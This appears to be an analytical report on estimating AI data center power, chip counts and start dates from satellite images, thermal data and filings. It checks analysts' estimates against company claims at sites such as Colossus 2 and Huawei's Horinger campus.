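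Independent tests are scarce. HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied science team, explored using free Landsat 8 thermal images to assess the temperature of a data center in Atlanta. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters, so one pixel covers as much ground as 800 SatVu pixels and can blend the heat from a whole cooling yard with that from the roof next to it.

Even a sharp thermal image doesn't directly measure load, because it shows how warm a surface is, not how much heat is leaving it. Near room temperature, a surface radiates about 6 watts more per square meter for each degree Celsius it warms. A chiller with a top surface of 30 square meters, 10°C warmer than its surroundings, radiates an extra 1.8 kW. The chiller may be removing 2 MW of heat, about a thousand times as much, and nearly all of that heat leaves as warm air. A small change in wind or sunshine could affect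 the surface temperature as much as a large change in load.

Heat is therefore better for telling whether a machine is on than for estimating its power in megawatts. It can help estimate load if the machines' ratings are known. For example, SynMax used thermal images to help estimate the output of the generators at Vineland, New Jersey.

Heat also doesn't show what kind of computing a site is doing. SynMax flew a thermal drone over Abilene's first two buildings and found heat across all their cooling equipment, which is strong evidence that they were running. SynMax called this "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on Nvidia GB200 chips, but the bitcoin mine in Rockdale also gives off heat, and thermal images can't be used to distinguish one chip from another.

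### The dispute over Vineland

The Vineland data center, which Nebius rents to supply computing to Microsoft, is a useful test because several observers tried to determine when it began operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight on March 9, 2026. The first building's cooling equipment was all in place but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not operating. Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* collect conflicting evidence.

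| Date | Evidence | What the observer or company concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Chillers for half the building | Knuhtsen and colleagues: 25 MW delivered |
| November 2025 and February 2026 | Nebius's annual filing | Nebius: first two batches of capacity delivered to Microsoft |
| January–February 2026 | Estimate based on chiller installation | Knuhtsen and colleagues: all 50 MW complete |
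| March 9, 2026 | Cold cooling equipment | SynMax: not operating |
| March 2026 | Residents' videos of a persistent hum | Cleanview: source unclear |
| April 15, 2026 | About 30 chillers in a sharp satellite image | Epoch AI: operational since early 2026 |
| June 2026 | Generator yard, partly from thermal images | SynMax: 35 to 50 MW of generators running |

The drone images are the most direct evidence of activity at the site on March 9, although SynMax sells such flights and had already suspected a delay. The power supply supports SynMax's conclusion, because the plan included only about 5 MW from the grid and Cleanview saw none of the planned gas engines in a January image. Epoch AI and Knuhtsen et al. relied mainly on chillers, which indicate a site's capacity rather than its load.

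An on-time delivery by Nebius doesn't prove that the chips in Vineland were working, because its contract allows for alternative capacity if a delivery is late. The most likely explanation is that the building had most of its cooling by February but began drawing tens of megawatts only between March and June. The drone flight doesn't rule out a small earlier start, because the chillers might have looked cold on a cool day even with a few megawatts of computers running.

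### Dating a start without a visible sign

When no image shows a building running, analysts estimate its start from the last construction stage they can date.

| Last visible stage | Rule | Example from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished roof | Add 150 days, or wait for cooling and power if they take longer | Its default for American sites |
| Finished building | Add three months to install the servers | A building at Horinger |
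| New foundation | Add the time an earlier building took | Omaha Building 4: 20 months, so January 2028 |
| Cleared land | Add a delay after the previous building | Omaha Building 5: six months, so July 2028 |

Epoch AI uses judgment in applying the 150-day rule. It judged Omaha's first building operational six months after its roof was complete, and the second after eight months, because its cooling towers took longer. The estimates for Buildings 4 and 5 are much weaker. The Building 4 estimate assumed that foundation work would start at the end of May 2026, and the land was still empty on May 15.

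In clear weather, an analyst can usually date a roof to within a week or so, because low-resolution images are available about every three days. Most of the error comes from estimating how long the indoor work takes. The gaps at Omaha were one to three months longer than the default, and the correction at Abilene was about two months. An error of two or three months therefore seems normal for a building with a finished roof.

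Unusual construction can cause larger errors. Meta put chips in large tents with prefabricated power and cooling while its permanent buildings were still under construction. SynMax reports that the first structures at one site appeared eight weeks after land clearing began. It treats such projects as outliers when it calculates normal building times. The order of construction can also vary. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a building in China that had all its chillers but no finished roof, so counting from the roof's completion would ignore work already done.

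### Ajman: a schedule checked against images

Satellite images can disprove a company's claim about its progress long before the computers could be running. In October 2024, Khazna announced that its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it said that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists report compared this claim with an image from April 3, which showed unfinished foundations and largely bare ground in the eastern part of the site.

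Eighteen days passed between the image and the announcement, so the image alone leaves a little doubt, but later images remove most of it. They show that workers were still covering the foundation layer with what looked like concrete in late May and June, and that the metal frame was only nearing completion on August 22. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the main frame was certainly not finished in April.

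The same April announcement moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, at least 15 months after the original opening date. The whole site may be delayed longer, because the new date covers only the first phase. The roof was well advanced by November 13, 2025. If workers finished it by the end of that year, the 150-day rule would put the start around the end of May 2026, about seven months before Khazna's revised date. A default based on fast American projects may be too short for a developer building its first data center of this kind.

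### How many projects are late?

SynMax has applied similar checks to the whole US market. In April 2026, the Financial Times used its data to report that nearly 40% of the data centers due that year were at risk of delay. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) relayed the finding that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. These were forecasts, made with more than eight months of the year left.

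SynMax looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundations. According to Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026), it then compares a project's progress with IIR's industry benchmarks. It also checks permits and public statements, and interviews people on the ground. Some cases need little modeling. SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a 50 MW data center in Warrenton, Virginia, that was due on June 30, 2026 but had no cleared land in September 2025.

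Projects under construction are harder to judge. SynMax's completion estimates for the first building at the Shackelford County campus in Texas ranged from December 2026 to the end of 2027. The developer, Vantage, had promised that building for the second half of 2026, so it would be on time if SynMax's earliest estimate held. The full ten-building campus clearly would not be ready by then. Whether the project counts as late therefore depends on which promise the analyst checks, which may partly explain why Oracle insisted it was on schedule.

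The 40% figure also depends on which projects are in the list. Knuhtsen and colleagues criticized a separate study, by Sightline Climate, for counting speculative announcements. That study found that up to half of the world's 2026 projects could be delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The criticism probably applies to SynMax's figure too, because SynMax starts from IIR's database of proposed projects and some of its examples had no construction. The 40% is better evidence that announced dates are unreliable than that builders are falling behind.

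SynMax had estimated in September 2025 that about 22% of the capacity due in 2025 and 2026 faced delays. The increase to 40% doesn't show that delays nearly doubled, because the first figure is a share of gigawatts over two years and the second is a share of projects in one. SynMax also estimated in April 2026 that builders had not started on more than 60% of the projects due in 2027. Many of those could still open on time. Axios gives 12 to 18 months as a typical construction time, so a project due at the end of 2027 would need to break ground between June and December 2026.

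## How accurate have the estimates been?

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model's estimates with other figures for the same sites, and the errors were mostly small. But there have been few of these checks, and Epoch AI had already used some of the same figures to adjust the model. A harder test came in 2026 at Colossus 2 in Memphis, where Epoch AI publicly contradicted Elon Musk and the site's owner later released its own numbers.

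### Epoch AI's error figures

Epoch AI gives four indications of how far its estimates may be off:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Two sites with a known cooling capacity | "Near-perfect" match |
| Sites with some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips | Model's estimate was 77% to 118% of the reference |
| Any estimate of IT power | Within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time |
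| Range suggested by manufacturers' specifications | Up to a factor of two either way |

A factor of 1.4 means that a site listed at 100 MW has an 80% chance of having between 71 and 140 MW. If that holds for all 96 sites in the database, about 19 of them are off by more than a factor of 1.4. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% range would extend a factor of 1.54 either way, and about one estimate in 120 would be off by more than a factor of two. Errors that large are probably more common, because an analyst who misidentifies the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Microsoft's Fairwater site, can be wrong by much more.

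Two near-perfect matches are a very small sample. They also test only the estimate of cooling capacity, which the analyst still has to convert to IT power. Google's Omaha site is probably one of the two. Its permit implies that each building has about a third more cooling capacity than the IT power Epoch AI lists for it, so an analyst could estimate the cooling exactly and still overestimate the IT power.

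The range of 77% to 118% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data. An earlier Epoch AI page, on construction speeds, put the errors at up to a factor of 1.5, while the current range implies at most 1.3. The improvement may be real, but a model that fits the sites used to adjust it won't necessarily fit new ones. For example, the floor-area model for hyperscale sites lost most of its accuracy when researchers tested it in unfamiliar climates. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 allows for part of this problem, since it is somewhat wider than the errors Epoch AI observed.

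Some of the reference values are estimates. Epoch AI trusts IT power calculated from the number of chips more than a figure based on counting fans, but the calculation is accurate only if the reported number of chips is. Errors in the reference values make the model look less accurate than it is if they are unrelated to the model's own errors, but more accurate than it is if Epoch AI tuned the model to match the wrong values.

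The sites with reference values may not be typical, because a company disclosed its chips or an official published a permit for them, which also makes them easier to analyze. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, so the accuracy figures exclude them.

The Federation of American Scientists report also compares Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1, roughly 200 to 500 MW, with a published capacity of 300 MW and considers them consistent. The range is so wide that it would have fitted almost any plausible capacity. The 300 MW figure is the power that the Memphis utility agreed to supply, and it excludes the site's gas turbines.

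### Colossus 2 and the disputed gigawatt

The SemiAnalysis report *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the Colossus 2 data center on August 22, 2025. It estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 chillers on September 8 and also concludes that they could support 200 MW.

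The power supply was harder to find. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues saw a large cooling system at the Memphis building but no substation or turbines beside it. They traced the building's electricity to a former power plant just across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was running seven 35 MW gas turbines.

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". He said it would reach 1.5 GW in April. Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, reported the one-gigawatt capacity as fact.

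Epoch AI replied on January 19 that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. It said the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, gives the cooling capacity as 350 MW. The article dates Musk's announcement to January 19, but the post it reproduces is dated January 17.

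The timing of the images doesn't explain the disagreement, because Epoch AI had an image from January 13, four days before Musk's post. That image showed one new array of large fans almost complete and two more under construction.

Musk didn't specify whether he meant IT power or facility power, but the cooling that Epoch AI estimated would not support 1 GW of either. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1 GW of facility power corresponds to 714 MW of IT power, which needs about 785 MW of cooling. Twice Epoch AI's estimate would be only 700 MW.

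### What SpaceX's filing confirms

SpaceX described the site in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes from the filing in a post dated May 20, 2026. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in an S-1, which makes it better evidence than a social media post. The passages quoted by Epoch AI describe three groups of chips:

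| Group | Chips | "Compute power" | When Epoch AI counts it as running |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | April 2026 |
| Next expansion | At least 220,000 more GB300s | Over 400 MW more | June 2026 |

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers alone. That fits the chip count, since 210 MW divided by 110,000 chips is about 1.9 kW per chip, close to the GB200's server power.

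These figures contradict Musk's claim. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* describes the last group as still planned at the time of the filing. Even if both earlier clusters were already running in January, they would have had 430 MW of server power. That corresponds to 490 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.4, about 690 MW of facility power.

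Musk's post said the gigawatt cluster was already operational, although he may have been describing the finished cluster. At 1.9 kW each, its 550,000 chips would need 1.05 GW of server power.

The filing doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figure of 350 MW. The quoted passages give the size of each cluster but no cooling capacity, and Epoch AI worked out the starting dates from images and Musk's posts. If its dates are right, the site had 239 MW of IT power in January. The cooling capacity would then have been well above what the chips needed, which is plausible because xAI was installing equipment for the second cluster.

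SpaceX hasn't withdrawn the claim. Its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, describes xAI as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but gives no date. The same document puts the combined compute power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at about 1.0 GW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 works out to roughly 300 MW of server power, so the two sites would have had only about 730 MW without the expansion. SpaceX must have counted at least part of the expansion to reach 1.0 GW, unless Colossus 1 is much larger than Epoch AI estimates.

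### How close were the megawatts?

Epoch AI returned to the site with an image from June 15. It reports 830 MW based on the filing, about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the turbines. The close agreement is partly an illusion, because the first figure is server power and the other two are IT power. An analyst has to multiply the first by Epoch AI's IT overhead of 1.14 before comparing it with them:

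| Basis | Published figure | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing | 830 MW of server power | 946 MW |
| Epoch AI's cooling count | 850 MW of IT power | 850 MW |
| Epoch AI's turbine count | 900 MW of IT power | 900 MW |
| Cleanview's turbine count, mid-May | 1.3 GW of generating capacity | About 930 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 |

The estimates still agree well, with the cooling count 10% below the filing. Cleanview estimated that the Southaven plant had 59 turbines and says they supply all of the site's power. Some are presumably spares, so the available power may be lower than the figure in the table. A 10% difference at this site equals about 45,000 chips, so the cooling count isn't precise enough to show whether xAI had installed all of its chips.

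Epoch AI lists 946 MW for Colossus 2, which is exactly the value calculated from the filing's figures. The earlier entries in its timeline fit the same pattern (210 × 1.14 is 239 MW, and 430 × 1.14 is 490 MW). Epoch AI therefore seems to have revised its history of the site after SpaceX published its figures. The revision makes the database more accurate, but it also means that comparing those entries with the filing is not an independent test of the database's accuracy.

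The fairest test compares the filing with estimates made before it. The two estimates of 200 MW from late summer 2025 were about 16% below the 239 MW of IT power that the filing implies for the first cluster. An error of that size is within the range Epoch AI reports for other sites, though the gap may not all be error if xAI added more chillers before October.

SemiAnalysis published its figure of 110,000 GB200s eight months before SpaceX filed the same number. The figure may not have come from the images alone. SemiAnalysis mentions xAI's chip allocations from Nvidia in its report, so the company may have known how many chips xAI had ordered.

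A later company figure is harder to compare with the estimates because it is unclear which kind of power it measures. The Decoder reports that SpaceX gave its total capacity as 1.4 GW in its second-quarter report. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.13 GW of server power, 1.29 GW of IT power, or 1.8 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. If SpaceX meant IT power, Epoch AI's total was nearly right, at 8% below the company's figure, but it was too low if SpaceX meant server power and too high if it meant facility power.

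### Forecasts have been less accurate

An estimate of a site's present capacity depends mostly on equipment that analysts can see. A forecast also depends on the company's plans, chip deliveries and how fast builders work. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026:

| Site | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January | About 1.24 GW by early December |
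| Colossus 2 | February | Passed 1 GW between April 6 and June 15 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March, borderline | Held the record for computing capacity at some point before mid-June |
| Meta Prometheus | May | Also held the record at some point before mid-June |
| Stargate Abilene | July | About 880 MW in September |

The original forecast for Colossus 2 was between one and four months too early. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site had about 690 MW of facility power on April 6 and 1.3 GW on June 15. In January, Epoch AI revised its forecast to May, which fits those dates. Musk's forecast of 1.5 GW in April was wrong whether he meant IT power or facility power.

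The forecast of when Abilene would pass 1 GW was at least two months too early. Oracle's September update covered only six buildings, and at Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW each, the site needed seven.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, so New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power in December corresponds to 1.24 GW of facility power. The site had therefore passed the mark by December, but that figure doesn't show whether it did so in January.

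The other two forecasts are harder to score. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) lists New Carlisle, Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (the Fayetteville site) among the record holders for computing capacity. That record is measured in H100 equivalents, so a site with efficient chips could hold it with less than 1 GW. TechSpot reported an Epoch AI figure of about 691 MW for Prometheus, apparently from around the start of 2026. If that was facility power, the site still had to grow by about 45% to meet the May forecast.

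Both clear misses were too early, and there are good reasons to expect more errors in that direction. Epoch AI relied partly on company timelines, which tend to be optimistic. It also defined each date as the earliest point at which it expected a site to reach the threshold, according to its page on construction speeds. Data center projects are more likely to run late than early, so the dates in forecasts like these will usually need to be moved later.

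Epoch AI also overestimated how large Colossus 2 would become in 2026. It predicted a capacity of 1.4 million H100e, about what 550,000 GB200s would provide. In early December, it listed 1.11 million H100e, or 21% less.

Timing errors matter a lot at a site that grows this quickly. Colossus 2 gained 456 MW of IT power between Epoch AI's entries for April 6 and June 15, or about 195 MW every 30 days. An analyst who got its final size right but its schedule wrong by a month could misjudge its capacity on a given date by more than the cooling model did in June.

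Epoch AI's next forecast for the site, 1,531 MW of IT power in February 2027, is less certain than its present figure. Epoch AI expects enough new cooling arrays for only about 1,390 MW and assumes that xAI would use mobile coolers for the rest.

### Why Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis rank sites differently

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agreed closely on the first stage of Colossus 2, but their rankings of the largest data centers look quite different. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares their rankings from the start of the year. Epoch AI had New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis' top two were groups of Google sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio.

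Both figures could be right, because most of the difference comes from what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI each count as one data center. SemiAnalysis groups campuses that can train a model together over fast network links, so its Omaha group includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch AI lists campuses separately and gives Google Omaha 237 MW of IT power, far below the largest campuses on its list.

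Grouping campuses makes sense for estimating how large a model Google could train, because Google can spread training across several sites. Listing them separately makes more sense for checking a permit or comparing an estimate with a satellite image.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also differ in whether they include ordinary computing. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's Columbus sites had more than 1 GW of computing capacity but used only about 500 MW of it for AI. Epoch AI's capacity estimates count only AI chips. A reader who missed this difference could mistake it for a twofold disagreement.

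Dates and units can also cause confusion. The chart by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues shows when a data center is ready, not when its chips start running. Data Center Richness describes Epoch AI's 1 GW mark as IT power, but Epoch AI defined it as facility power.

The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which organization is more accurate. SemiAnalysis' model covers about 5,000 facilities, far more than Epoch AI's, but outsiders can compare the two only where SemiAnalysis publishes a number for a single site. At Colossus 2, their chiller counts differed by only two, and xAI could have added two more in the 17 days between the images. But analysts who use the same method can make the same mistake, so the filing is a better check than their agreement.

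### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's objection in late 2024 was about the number, type and power consumption of the chips, not the visibility of data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they wrote with other researchers earlier that year, says most data centers are probably easy to identify from above. It warns that finding one doesn't reveal which AI models run there, and that the owners would have to monitor and report how customers use their computers.

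Later results answer much of the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Estimates within 10% to 20% of a company's own figures, as at Colossus 2, are accurate enough to track growth in an industry where sites double in size within months. Analysts can also use them to disprove an exaggerated claim without knowing anything about the chips, because 350 MW of cooling can't support a gigawatt of computers of any kind.

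But these are estimates of power *capacity*, and Heim and Pilz wrote about consumption. Moving fans and thermal images can show that a site is running, but they don't reliably show how much power it draws, so this part of the objection still stands.

Analysts can estimate the number of chips fairly well if they know the type. In June, the cooling at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power, enough for 407,000 GB200s at 2,088 watts each, which is 7% below the 440,000 chips in SpaceX's filing. An analyst who thought the chips were H100s would estimate 585,000 of them from the same cooling, and would put the computing capacity at 585,000 H100e instead of about 1.03 million.

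The part of the objection about chip type therefore still holds almost entirely. Information about the chip types at Colossus 2 came from SpaceX and Musk. For most other sites, Epoch AI infers the types from sales and ownership estimates. The Federation of American Scientists report suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could show where a company plans to install rows of racks. This might help analysts estimate the number of racks, but it wouldn't show which chips go in them.

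*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents a related argument for tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on data centers. It notes that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, and that AI accounts for less than a fifth of the power data centers use. Epoch AI's results at Omaha and Colossus 2 don't address this argument, because both sites have hundreds of megawatts of capacity. An error of 20% at a huge site doesn't show how often analysts would recognize a 6 MW cluster as an AI data center.

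Documents, rather than images, also showed how the chips at Colossus 2 were being used. In the filing quoted by Willison, SpaceX said it was training Grok 5, its next AI model, at the site. It had also agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic, with the amount increasing during May and June.

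## How well does the method work in China?

Satellites photograph Inner Mongolia as clearly as Texas, so analysts can estimate a building's power capacity from its cooling equipment about equally well in both places. Estimating computing capacity from that power capacity is much harder in China, because the chips could be Huawei's, weakened Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, or smuggled Nvidia chips. The most efficient of these provide about six times as much computing per megawatt as the least efficient. Analysts also have fewer permits and filings to help them work out which chips a site holds.

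### Horinger: from images to megawatts

Huawei's campus at Horinger, outside Hohhot, is a good test case because Cottier and Bye published each step of their estimate. Builders began clearing land for its three zones in October 2023, and data centers have since replaced villages there.

Cottier and Bye first had to separate the AI buildings from the ordinary ones. They compared cooling equipment, which differs greatly between the zones. The buildings themselves are nearly identical in all three zones, so an estimate based on floor area would have given them all about the same power. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and they could see no cooling equipment on another. Two buildings in the South zone had many more units. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, so the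 North zone was probably not just partway through installation. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out, so their result covers the campus's AI buildings and not its total power.

The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings. Epoch AI then allowed for empty racks by multiplying each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. That reduces the total to 216 MW. Epoch AI's timeline implies the following figures for each building:

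| Building | Signs that it is running | IT power after the reduction | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Fan ghosts in June 2025, water vapor in March 2026 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (South) | Fan ghosts and parked cars in May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | Fan ghosts in August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | None yet, expected in December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

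The first three buildings add up to 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Building 5 accounts for about half of both, but the evidence that it is running is the weakest of the three. It looked finished, and some of its fans were turning in August. If the fans were running only for a test, the campus had about 41,000 H100e in operation, half the published estimate.

### From megawatts to chips

Cottier and Bye inferred which chips each building holds from estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They inferred a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs for Building 1, and only 910Cs for the others. The three running buildings would then hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

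The value of 0.76 H100e for a 910C comes from Huawei's disclosures, and another published figure supports it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a Huawei system in which 384 of these chips together perform 300 petaflops (300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) with 16-bit numbers, or 0.78 petaflops per chip. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, so a 910C equals 0.79 H100e on this measure.

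Cottier and Bye also compared their result with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. This check is weak because half or twice as many chips would also have fit within the supply.

The assumption about Building 5 is again the least secure. Epoch AI reports in its study of Huawei's plans that Huawei was already mass-producing a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, in the first quarter of 2026. Some of those chips could have reached Building 5, which opened in August. That would lower the estimate, because the newer chip is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic.

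### Megawatts are not comparable between countries

Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. The difference comes almost entirely from the chips. Two other Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database show that megawatts can be misleading even within China:

| Site | Assumed chips | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,175 |
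| VNET, Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 557 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 189 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Alibaba's site has almost exactly the same IT power as Horinger, but its estimated computing capacity is 60% lower because Epoch AI assumes it uses Nvidia's H20s. These chips are better at serving users than their H100e rating suggests.

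The figures for Colossus 2 date from June, and the site is still growing. Epoch AI also gives higher figures, 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. With those, Horinger would have about 5% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but Colossus 2 would still have about 1,180 H100e per megawatt.

VNET's campus and Horinger should have nearly the same ratio, since Epoch AI assumes mostly the same chip at both. But VNET's ratio is about 15% higher, even when Horinger's first building, which has older chips, is excluded. Epoch AI must therefore have assumed different amounts of power per chip at the two sites. An error of that size matters little in a comparison with Colossus 2, but it could change the ranking of similar Chinese sites.

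Huawei's next chips will lower Horinger's ratio further. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950s, and Epoch AI expects it to add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e in early 2028. That is about 274 H100e per megawatt. The 910C's larger computing dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and uses smaller dies, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. Nvidia's chips have become more efficient with each generation, so an analyst used to them would probably have expected Building 6 to have a higher ratio than the older buildings.

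The real gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is probably wider than the table shows. Epoch AI says Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei's chips are likely to spend more time waiting for data.

### What the documents added at Horinger

The images supplied the physical measurements, and documents and sales estimates supplied almost everything about the chips:

| Input | Value | Source |
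|---|---|---|
| AI buildings | Four | Images of cooling equipment, supported by Huawei's descriptions of its servers |
| Power capacity | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Buildings in operation | Three | Images |
| Racks in use | About 76% | A reported figure for the Horinger New Area |
| Type of chip | Mostly Ascend 910C | Estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Speed of a 910C | 0.76 H100e | Huawei's disclosures |
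| Start of Building 2 | December 2026 | A local government announcement, plus three months |

Without the occupancy figure, an analyst would assume full racks and estimate that the three running buildings have about 224 MW of IT power instead of 170 MW, and about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

Not knowing the type of chip would matter much more. At Zhangbei's ratio, 224 MW would give 42,000 H100e, and at Colossus 2's ratio, 263,000, a sixfold range before allowing for any error in the power estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval, which also includes other errors, is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a fourfold range.

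The higher figure is possible even though China can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, because chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 660,000 H100e of computing capacity was smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest that smuggling is extensive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own flagship campus with a competitor's chips, so knowing the owner rules out most of the range for Horinger. An analyst can't narrow the range so easily at a site whose owner or tenant is unknown.

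Less documentation is available for VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. VNET builds data centers and rents them out. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment and inferred its chips from those available in China. It assumed that each building opened three months after builders finished the structure. It lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both roles as speculative.

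The estimate of 123,000 H100e for VNET is about 50% higher than the one for Horinger, whereas Cottier and Bye say the VNET site probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger. Different assumptions about occupancy may explain the discrepancy. If Epoch AI counted all of VNET's racks as full, applying Horinger's 76% occupancy would reduce the estimate to about 93,000 H100e. Chip sales are another reason to treat the VNET estimate with caution. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the site would need about 162,000 910Cs. The two campuses together would then hold 29% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

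Images can sometimes make up for missing documents. At Zhangbei in December 2025, some chillers on two buildings had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it, so Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were off. It waited until January to add the last three buildings, and adding them doubled its estimate for the site.

### Substitutes for American permits

An air-quality permit in Texas can give the number, model and power of every turbine on a site. Chinese sources are more scattered, and most describe what someone plans to build:

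| Source | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signing ceremony or project approval | The developer, location and planned size | The developer may change the plan or never get the chips |
| Energy review | Expected electricity use | A forecast from before construction |
| Tender | Equipment that a public body or state-owned company wants to buy | Private companies can buy without one |
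| Completion filing | When builders finished | Installing the servers takes months longer |
| State media | Company names and local totals | Promotional, often with unclear dates and units |

The completion filing is the most reliable of these for dating a building, because it covers work that has already happened. At Horinger, the local government announced one for Building 2 around September 23, 2026, and called it a critical step toward operation. Images had shown the structure complete in June, with construction equipment still around it, so the three-month rule would have put the opening in September. The filing moved that estimate modestly, to December, and also confirmed that the building was not yet running.

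Project approvals are much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes projects that local authorities approved, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. The plans called for H100s and H200s, which US rules bar from China. The approvals show that developers were willing to name these chips in official paperwork, not that they could get them, though the smuggling estimates are high enough that 115,000 chips is possible. Satellite images could show whether the buildings went up and have the cooling for such chips, so the approvals are more useful for finding sites to check than for counting chips.

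Large projects in China must pass an energy review before construction. The review estimates how much electricity the project will use, so it would be closer to an American permit where local authorities publish it. Tenders can name specific equipment, and ChinaTalk used them in estimating how much computing Chinese companies can access in foreign data centers. Inside China, tenders should be most helpful for the state-owned telecom carriers, which own about a third of the country's data center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), SemiAnalysis' introduction to its model of the Chinese market.

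Company filings cover less of the market in China than in the United States. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity, but ByteDance is private and doesn't publish annual reports as its American competitors do. It also rents nearly all of its space, so its name may not appear in construction documents. Only two Chinese data center landlords, GDS and VNET, are listed in the United States, and they won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026.

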